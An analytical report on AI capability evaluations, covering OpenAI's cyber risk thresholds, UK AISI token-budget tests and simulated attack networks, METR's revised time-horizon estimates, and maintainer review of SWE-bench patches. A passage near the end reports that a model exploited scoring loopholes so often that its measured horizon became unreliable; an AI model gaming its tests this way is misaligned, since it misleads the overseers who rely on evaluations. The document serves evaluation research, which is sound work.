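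Whether GPT-5 reached the High level matters more. XBOW's agent found and exploited flaws in live websites without a person guiding each step. This closely resembles the second route to High, automating the discovery and use of flaws. But the agent could already do this with the alloy, so GPT-5 improved an existing ability rather than creating a new one. OpenAI also considers flaws in web applications less useful for serious operations than flaws in operating systems. Neither XBOW nor Palisade showed GPT-5 completing a whole attack on a well-defended network.

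The decision would therefore probably have stood. OpenAI's later decisions support this. It kept two much higher-scoring models below High, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.2-Codex in December, because it judged them not consistent enough for sustained operations. These decisions show how OpenAI applied its threshold, but not whether the threshold was in the right place. OpenAI held that excelling on all its tests was necessary but not sufficient for High. The post *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max* objects that a model which excels on every test should count as at least High, and that a developer who disagrees needs harder tests.

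### From 27% to 76%

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reported contest scores of 27% for GPT-5 in August and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. If GPT-5 could have scored close to 76% with a better setup, the August score greatly understated what it could do.

New questions do not explain the rise from 27% to 76%. OpenAI rebuilt its set of contest challenges in July 2025, for ChatGPT agent. It added more recent contests and removed trivial tasks, which lowered scores by roughly 30 to 50%. It also ran o3 again on the new set, so the comparison of o3 with GPT-5 was fair. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) divides OpenAI's contest scores into two series, one for models up to o3 and one for GPT-5 and later models. The 27% and the 76% are both in the later series, and OpenAI described the same number of attempts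 and the same scoring rule for both.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could keep working for longer than earlier OpenAI models. A language model's context window limits how much text it can hold at once, and a hacking attempt quickly fills the window with the output of commands. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the first model OpenAI trained to use compaction, in which the model condenses its earlier work and continues in a new window. OpenAI let it use up to ten windows in the hacking tests, according to the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), and named the ability to work on long tasks as one of the main causes of the improvement. Fouad Matin of OpenAI made the same point in Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, and added that the brute-force attacks this makes possible would be caught "pretty easily" in a defended environment.

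But nearly half of the rise came before compaction. On 15 September OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 with further training on programming. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) reports a significant improvement on contests and ranges, and *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max* gives GPT-5-Codex's contest score as 50%, which accounts for 23 of the 49 points in less than six weeks. The addendum does not describe the test setup, so changes to the setup could explain part of the gain, but the extra training is the more obvious cause. Outside attackers did not have GPT-5's weights and could not easily have repeated that training. So most of these 23 points are not evidence that OpenAI had understated what attackers could do with GPT-5 in August.

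The other 26 points are harder to divide. Pattern Labs, by then renamed Irregular, tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max without making full use of compaction, and the model's advantage disappeared. It solved 26 of 41 challenges, while GPT-5 solved 29. This suggests that the long runs were essential to the gain. It does not follow that GPT-5 would have gained as much from them, since it lacked the training to work across windows. OpenAI would have had to run GPT-5 with ten windows to find out, and it published no such result. (Irregular later made its own test more generous as well: OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reports that it allowed 1,000 turns per challenge, up from the 50 it gave GPT-5.)

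In February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High. Its contest score only matched that of GPT-5.2-Codex, so the contest did not decide this classification either. The largest gain was on the simulated networks, where it solved 80% of the scenarios against 53% for its predecessor. It was also slightly more consistent at attacking web applications, with 90% against 87%. OpenAI wrote that it was not certain the model had High capability but could no longer rule it out, because the model had passed the thresholds on all three kinds of test. GPT-5.4 Thinking followed in March as the first general-purpose model with safeguards for that level, according to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

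## Retesting with larger compute budgets at the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI published no result for GPT-5 with the long runs it later gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so its tests can't show how much better GPT-5 would have done with longer runs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested how larger compute budgets affect models' results on its own hacking tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* includes the results for ten models, among them GPT-5. Each model could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt, with compaction to keep long runs going. The results suggest that hacking tests with ordinary budgets understate what recent models can do, and that they do so by more for newer models.

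### How one long run tests many budgets

AISI ran each model five times on each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks. For every attempt, it recorded how many tokens the model had used when it found the flag. From these counts, AISI could calculate what share of the attempts would have succeeded with any smaller budget.

Suppose a model attempts a task five times. It succeeds after 0.8 million tokens on one attempt, 6 million on another and 31 million on a third, and it fails on the other two. Its score is 20% with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, 40% with 10 million and 60% with 50 million. These scores form a rising curve when plotted against the budget, and a conventional test measures only one point on it.

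If the curve is still rising where the budget ends, the score is only a lower bound. To check this, McFadyen and the other researchers behind the study calculated the slope at the end of each curve:

slope = (score at full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀ 2

The slope is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and the researchers treated any slope below 1 as flat. By this measure, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. But 1 is a low threshold, since it means a gain of only 0.3 points when the budget doubles. With 355 attempts per model, two late successes are enough to exceed that gain.

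AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes an experiment with Irregular, gives a better idea of the size of the effect. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points to the success rate. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that goes from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, which could take it across a capability threshold. At that rate of a little over five points per doubling, the next five points would require nearly 100 million tokens, and the five after that nearly 200 million.

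Models released before November 2025 gained less from the larger budgets than newer ones did. Many earlier models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly added cost. GPT-5 would therefore probably have gained something from longer runs in OpenAI's tests, but less than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did. AISI used the same type of scaffold for old and new models, but could not say exactly how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the scaffold.

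Readers of published scores often can't tell whether a budget was too small. McFadyen and colleagues found that 42 of 61 sources of benchmark results gave no token limit.

### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

Tasks that take a skilled human longer also take a model more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares human time with the fewest tokens that any model needed to solve each task, using 78 of AISI's hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week of work takes billions. Tasks vary a lot around this trend, and AISI has checked it only for hacking and software.

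A model capped at 2.5 million tokens has more than enough for a ten-minute task but may run out partway through a ten-hour one, even if it was making good progress. The tester will record the same failure as for a model that was stuck. This lowers the estimated time horizon, which depends on how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

AISI estimated models' time horizon, the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For the most capable models at the time, it rose from about 2 hours to 14. If we treat the 2 hours as an estimate of what these models could do with the larger budget, the log ratio is ln(2/14), or −1.95, which is a very large understatement.

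The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in its suite took 12 hours and only six tasks took eight hours or more. AISI also reported that without the 2.5-million-token cap, the newest models succeeded so often that it could not calculate their horizons. A statistical fit can still produce an estimate longer than the longest task, but that estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

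The budget also affects how fast models seem to be improving. Over the past year of releases, the trend in frontier horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, enough to shorten a doubling time of eight months to five. If a government used the low-budget trend to predict what well-funded attackers could do, its estimates would be too low today and further off with each new generation of models.

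AISI knew that its token cap lowered the scores. It kept the cap because a constant budget lets it compare models over time, and because its tasks were too easy for the best models without a cap. It also specified that its time horizon estimate was for "our testing setup, with 2.5M tokens per task". The estimate understates what the models can do only if someone cites it without that condition.

### A simulated company network

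AISI's best-known cyber range, "The Last Ones", shows the effect of the budget on a single long task. The Decoder describes a company network of about 20 machines, on which a model has to complete a 32-step attack to steal data from a protected internal database. AISI first estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours, and later raised the estimate to about 20.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. No model completed the cyber range with fewer than 30 million tokens. The paper reports gains of up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and the person running the model needed no special skill to get these gains. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps at 10 million tokens, so a 59% gain would bring it to between 15 and 16 steps.

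More tokens alone did not get any of the seven models through all 32 steps. The best single run completed 22, and the first full success came in April 2026 with a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. Models also improved quickly at a fixed budget. At 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024, averaged 1.7 steps, less than a fifth of what Opus 4.6 completed 18 months later.

### Where extra tokens added little

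Outside hacking, the results varied a great deal. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models much larger budgets than usual on five other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Hard mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
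| TerminalBench | Work at a command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised software scores by about 25%. The gains on the two software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, were small because the more generous published tests already allow enough tokens to get most of that improvement. A test at the low end of the usual range, around half a million tokens for SWE-Bench Pro, could still understate a model's ability considerably.

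On HealthBench, every model's performance levelled off within the usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work. A program either runs or crashes, and an attack either gains access or fails, so the model can tell when it was wrong and try something else. It has no such check on its medical advice. The grading or the scaffold could also have hidden an improvement.

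The retests can also overstate what models can do. Models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and the attempt counted as a success if any of them was right. In half the attempts, the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the model got this feedback and 9.3 when it did not. Someone with a real research question has no answer key, so the larger figure overstates how much resubmitting would help them. This is much less of a problem for hacking, because an attacker can usually see whether an attack worked.

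Newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. A new model with a higher average score or a longer time horizon may therefore still fail at some tasks the old one could do.

### Whether an expensive success counts

A success that takes 50 million tokens belongs in the estimate if the people the estimate is about could pay for it. Almost any criminal could afford an attempt at AISI's capture-the-flag tasks. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 for an average attempt and less than $60 for the most expensive. The cost is a bigger problem for testers, who have to run many tasks several times. At $10 per attempt, five attempts at each of 71 tasks cost about $3,500 per model.

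Irregular proposed a measure called cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. To see how it works, take three invented budgets for the same task, with 100 attempts at each:

| Cost per attempt | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2 | $50 |
| $8 | 40 | $20 |
| $20 | 50 | $40 |

The expected cost per success is lowest when the budget for each attempt is neither very small nor very large. A very small budget wastes most of the money on attempts that stop too early, while a very large one spends much of the extra money on attempts that were already failing. AISI and Irregular found this pattern in real data on difficult challenges. A tester who sets a very low cap can therefore underestimate what even an attacker who wants to save money could do. An attacker determined to get into one particular company will keep paying past the most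 cost-effective budget, so results at that budget don't show the limit of a model's ability.

The more a run costs, the more it matters whose use of the model a test is meant to estimate. On MirrorCode, a test by Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one recent model used up to a billion tokens. That could cost thousands of dollars, which is little to a government but too much for many amateurs. A test that leaves out successes at that price understates what a government could do with the model on the day it is released. The same test may be right about what an amateur could do at first but wrong a year later, when the same tokens cost less.

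Cheaper tokens count as later tools, so they don't by themselves make an old estimate about amateurs wrong. But a success that testers dismiss as too expensive will probably become affordable, perhaps within months. The Decoder reports that two models with published weights matched the closed frontier models of four to five months earlier on 70 of AISI's hacking tasks, at a fraction of the cost.

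### What the simulated networks left out

So far the tests have mainly understated what models can do, but AISI's ranges also have features that make attacks too easy. AISI acknowledges that its earlier ranges had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off an alert. A model attacking The Last Ones also started with access to the network, and the designers had deliberately left a route for it to find.

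The lack of defenders probably affects the budget curves as well as the final scores. Much of the benefit of extra tokens comes from letting the model try again after a failure, and on an undefended network failures have no consequences. In a company with a security team, each failed attempt could raise an alarm, and the team could remove the intruder long before the model had used 100 million tokens. The gain from a larger budget would then be smaller than it was on the range.

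According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, a weakly defended range, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. It then failed every attempt at AISI's next and much harder network, Zero Energy. Anyone who took the first result as a sign that Sol could break into a well-secured company would have overestimated it, at least for the budget and prompts AISI used. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes AISI's caution that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

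### The Zero Energy tests

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, which simulates a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber security authority, reviewed the design. AISI did not plant a route for attackers, and the protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators and automatic protection on each machine. The model had to obtain the password hash, a scrambled form of the password, for the main administrator account in the research part of the network. It got no login details or hints.

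AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), covers the two Astra models and Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished (an unrelated fault ended the twelfth). Both models formed and tested hypotheses about the network and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer", so AISI had underestimated how soon models would succeed on it.

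| Median per run | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Cost | $429 | $168 |

The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, so a cap of 50 million would have stopped at least half of its runs before they succeeded. The fastest run cost about $50, or roughly 20 million tokens at the median run's price per token. With the 2.5-million-token cap that AISI uses for its time horizons, the model would almost certainly have scored zero out of 12.

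The setup error made the test easier than AISI intended. Models were supposed to break into the company's outward-facing machines first and then work inwards. But a mistake in the router's configuration let them disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, as Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. They could then skip the first stage and reach the protected internal services directly. AISI treats this as "assumed compromise", as though an attacker already had a foothold.

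Zero Energy was easier than a real network in other ways. It had no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. AISI had turned off some Windows protections, including Credential Guard, which protects stored login secrets, because they did not work well on its simulated machines. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, which gave the models less to search but fewer ways in.

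AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, which is appropriate for estimating the most the models can do but overstates what the released product can do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on.

Despite the error, AISI concludes that the models can compromise a more secure network without human help, using attack routes that nobody planted, and that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating. Under OpenAI's criteria, a model can reach that level in cybersecurity in two ways. One is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems. The other, which AISI had in mind, is to devise and carry out new "end-to-end" attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

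The first conclusion seems right, because the models still had to get from the internal network to the administrator's account with no credentials, and Sol failed from the same starting position. The error does weaken the support for the Critical rating, because an attack that skips the break-in is not quite end-to-end, although real attackers can sometimes get into a network by other means, such as a stolen password. The rating did not depend on this test, since OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra Critical based on its browser and operating-system attacks.

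AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair for networks like Zero Energy, where a better scaffold or human guidance could only improve the models' results. But the same models might do worse against a company with an active security team. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives some reason to think such a team would matter. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting flaws, where Sol scored 94% and 85%, but on evading detection it scored 52% to Sol's 51%. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra did not successfully attack "fully hardened targets", which suggests that Irregular's hardest targets were harder than Zero Energy or that its tests gave the model less opportunity.

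The next version of Zero Energy will test an attacker starting outside the network separately from one who already has a foothold. AISI has also said it is adding active defences to its ranges. Until it reports results with them, we can't say how much their absence inflated the scores.

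## METR's revised time horizons: the same models estimated twice

AISI took the time horizon measure from METR, which introduced it in 2025 to track progress on software tasks. In January 2026, METR revised its tasks and testing software and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. Because the models were the same, the differences between the old and new estimates come from the changes in measurement.

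METR did not make all of the earlier estimates before the models were released. Its log dates the GPT-5 estimate to 6 August 2025, the day before release, but the Claude Opus 4.5 estimate to the month after release.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR first needs to know how long each task takes a person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), it timed skilled professionals with about five years' experience as they attempted most of the 170 tasks, which ranged in length from one second to 30 hours. For example, picking out a type of file by its name takes three seconds, while speeding up a program for testing trading strategies takes eight hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. If a task has no usable times, a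 researcher estimates its length.

The model then attempts each task several times, about eight in the original study, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR's staff also look for attempts that passed through a loophole. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, p, to the task's length, t:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

The fitting program finds the values of h and β that best match the model's results. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

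The formula is easier to read as odds: p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β. For a hypothetical model with h = 2 hours and β = 1, the odds of success are 4 to 1 (80%) on a 30-minute task and 1 to 4 (20%) on an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is 30 minutes, so a quarter of its 50% horizon. Real curves are usually shallower. In the recent METR figures listed in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the 50% horizon is roughly four to ten times as long as the 80% horizon.

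A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, however long the model takes. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The human time also depends on how well the person knows the project. When Kwa and colleagues tried some of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. METR's task lengths are closer to the contractors' times, so anyone who reads them as an experienced employee's hours will overestimate the model.

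METR calculates a 95% interval by repeatedly drawing random samples of the tasks and attempts and refitting the curve. The intervals have usually extended about a factor of two in each direction. To narrow them, METR needed more tasks, especially long ones. More attempts at the same tasks would not help much, because a model tends to pass or fail a given task consistently. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent.

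### The January 2026 revision

According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the revision removed 15 of the 170 tasks, changed 53 others and added 73, bringing the total to 228. The removed and changed tasks generally had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes that were easy to exploit. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also replaced Vivaria, its own software for running tests, with AISI's Inspect.

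METR published seven pairs of estimates in its announcement. They are in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Model | Earlier | Revised | ln(earlier / revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | −0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | −0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | −0.16 |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | −0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | −0.07 |
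| GPT-4 (1106, November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | +0.86 |
| GPT-4 (0314, March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | +0.43 |

If we treat the revised figures as the later-established values, five of the seven earlier estimates were too low. But the log ratios add up to +0.27, a mean of about +0.04, so the earlier estimates were on average about 4% too high.

The two summaries disagree because counting how many estimates were too low or too high ignores the size of the errors. The five low estimates were typically a little under 20% too low, while the two for GPT-4 were, on average, nearly double the revised figures. The mean also depends heavily on the November 2023 version of GPT-4. Without that model, it would be −0.10, and the earlier estimates would be about 9% too low on average. If we averaged the differences in minutes instead, the earlier estimates would be 21 minutes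 too low, mostly because of GPT-5.

Neither summary is good evidence that the estimates generally err in one direction. If each estimate were equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance of at least five out of seven being too low would be (21 + 7 + 1) / 128, or about 0.23, and the chance of a split at least that uneven in either direction would be about 0.45. The standard error of the mean log ratio is about 0.17, so a mean of 0.04 is well within the range expected by chance.

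### Older models went down and newer ones went up

Wikipedia's *METR* has a table of METR's data with old and new figures for eight more models, rounded to the minute:

| Model | Release | Earlier | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 7 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | June 2024 | 19 | 11 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 22 | 19 |
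| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | October 2024 | 30 | 20 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 41 | 38 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 173 | 237 |

With these included, the majority reverses, with nine of the fifteen earlier estimates too high and six too low. The mean log ratio is about +0.19, which means the earlier estimates were roughly 20% too high on average. A split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 61% of the time.

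The revision lowered the estimates for all nine models released by the end of 2024 and raised them for all six released since. Whether most of the original estimates were too high or too low therefore depends on how many older models are in the list. The revision mainly made the trend steeper, shortening the doubling time for models released since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the likely cause is that the new tasks have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

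Every model faced the same changes to the tasks, so the fifteen changes in estimated time horizon are not independent, although the sign test assumes they are. Kwa and colleagues had warned that errors are highly correlated between models, because a sample of unusually easy or hard tasks moves all the estimates together.

The large changes for the GPT-4 generation may partly reflect how the scale works for short tasks. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI models and compared this with how long it takes humans. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Increasing a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Between 2 and 30 minutes, a small change in a model's success rate can also change its horizon a lot.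 For some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, a curve that allows for this gives estimates outside METR's 95% intervals. GPT-4's log ratio of +0.86 probably exaggerates how far METR had misjudged its ability, and this inflates the average for the whole list.

### Separating the tasks from the software

METR ran three models on both sets of tasks with both programs, which is close to the ideal of rerunning an old test with one change at a time. The horizons are in minutes:

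| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

METR concluded that the software made only a small difference and that most of the change came from the tasks and random variation between runs. That seems right for the new tasks, where the two programs give almost the same results. On the old tasks, though, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, which suggests its scaffold suited them.

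The size of each effect depends on which change we make first. If we change o3's software first, the software lowers the estimate by 16 minutes and the new tasks raise it by 41. If we change the tasks first, they raise it by 22 minutes and the software raises it by 3. The total is 25 minutes in both cases, but there is no single correct way to divide it between the software and the tasks.

### Why the revised figure is not the truth

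Of the 228 tasks, 155 were in the old set, and about 100 of those did not change. An error in the tasks that METR kept would affect both estimates, so comparing them would not reveal it. The human times could easily contain such errors, because METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the other 26. The comparison would also miss the effect of anything else the two tests had in common, such as tight token budgets, which AISI found could lower a horizon several-fold.

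The uncertainty in each figure is also much larger than most of the changes. Six of the seven revised estimates in METR's announcement fall within the intervals around the earlier estimates, and the seventh, for the November 2023 GPT-4, falls outside by less than half a minute. After METR estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, one of the original study's main authors wrote in a note for METR that the "true" horizon might as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5.

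The revised figures are still probably better, since METR fixed faulty tasks and doubled the number of long ones. For Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But a change of 7%, as for Sonnet 3.7, is too small to count as an error in either direction.

### The March 2026 correction

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. METR explained later that month that its fitting program had penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model passes most of the tasks in the suite, and few tasks are long enough to show where it starts to fail. If its curve falls too slowly, it reaches 50% success at too long a task length, which overstates the model's time horizon. The same mistake tends to understate the horizons of weak models.

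The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.0, so its first estimate was about 21% too high by METR's later standard. Opus 4.5 fell from 320 minutes to about 4.9 hours (294 minutes), close to its original estimate of 289 minutes. The agreement is partly luck, because the original estimate used the old tasks and the same faulty fitting method.

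METR then tried other reasonable ways to analyse the data, and most of them lowered recent models' horizons further. Opus 4.6's horizon was the most sensitive to these choices because it was closest to the length of the longest tasks in the suite. In one check, METR counted all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better. The failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve of success rate against task length shallower. Without them, the curve was steeper and fell to 50% at a shorter task length.

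Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public reduced the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on those tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the machine-learning tasks that drove the difference. METR suspected that the drop showed how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. Errors in the human times could also be inflating the horizon, because the tasks listed as longest are likely to be ones whose lengths were overestimated. One rough correction for this would lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from 0 to 60%.

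These checks suggest that METR's figures for the strongest models of early 2026 were more likely too high than too low, at least as measurements of performance on its own kind of task. But METR may also underestimate horizons, because it uses only successful human attempts to set a task's length, which can make a task that defeats many people look shorter than it is. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the pace of progress is much better established than any single model's horizon.

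### Running out of tasks

METR reported in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that the revised suite was already nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do most of it. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she did not take the specific figure of 12 hours literally. In May METR added a warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

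Cheating made the problem worse. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited loopholes so often that its time horizon depended on how METR scored those attempts. According to Metavert, the horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted them as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

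In November, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including some that depend on judgement (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In one of these, models had to design new evaluations for METR, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

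## Coding benchmarks against the judgement of maintainers and developers

Programs mark most of METR's time-horizon tasks as passed or failed. They also mark models' solutions to SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems that became the standard public measure of how well models write code. OpenAI and Anthropic included SWE-bench Verified scores among their headline figures when they released new models. METR has since studied whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's code and whether AI tools save programmers time, both of which matter more to an employer than these scores.

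### Five hundred bug reports

Each problem in SWE-bench Verified comes from one of twelve open-source Python projects. The model gets a real bug report or feature request, plus the project's code from before anyone addressed it, and has to write a patch (a change to the code). According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), two groups of tests, both hidden from the model, decide the result. The first group fails on the old code and passes once the problem is fixed. The second group passes both before and after the fix, so it catches patches that break something else. The model gets credit only if its patch passes every test.

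The original SWE-bench, from 2023, had many vague problems and unfair tests. To make SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. Brand and Denain (2025) report in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer who knew the code could do 39% of the 500 in under 15 minutes and another 52% in under an hour. Nearly half the problems come from a single project, the web framework Django.

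### What the maintainers rejected

The maintainers of an open-source project read each proposed patch and decide whether to merge it into the official code. In a METR study published in March 2026, four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified problems. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest (a testing tool). The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems and came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

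The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, much as they would in their normal work, and METR did not tell them who or what had written each one. METR asked them to overlook one common fault, the absence of new tests for the changed code, and this instruction favoured the models. When maintainers would not merge a patch, they gave the main reason.

Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches for these problems, all merged years earlier. They accepted only 68%. METR treated the rejections as noise and divided the models' merge rates by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% counts as 50%.

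After this adjustment for noise, the merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score (standard error 2.7 points), compared with 35 points before it. Working back from these gaps, we estimate that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the problems and that maintainers accepted their patches on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Maintainers therefore rejected about 60% of the passing patches, or a little over 40% after the adjustment. METR describes the adjusted share as roughly half.

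The adjustment is uncertain, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. With only 47 human patches, the 95% range for the 68% figure runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap anywhere from 16 to 30 points. The comparison is also uneven, because the human patches had already been reviewed and revised before the projects merged them, while each model had a single attempt.

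Some of the rejected patches did not fix the reported problem, and some broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The reasons for rejection changed as models improved. Maintainers accepted hardly more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on many problems where Sonnet had failed the tests, Opus failed only on code quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Claude models.

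If a patch passes the tests without fixing the bug, the tests are faulty, because they were meant to check that the bug was fixed. The tests never checked for clumsy code, so when clumsy patches pass, the score overstates the model's performance only if someone reads it as the share of patches maintainers would merge.

METR also converted both sets of results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes according to the tests and 8 minutes according to the maintainers, a log ratio of +1.83 (ln(50/8)). That is nearly as large as the understatement AISI found when it raised its token budget, but in the opposite direction. The exact figures are uncertain because most of the problems are of similar length. METR considers only the large gap between the test and maintainer results well established, and it found only weak evidence that merge rates were improving more slowly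 than test scores.

The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so a strict reviewer could account for part of the difference.

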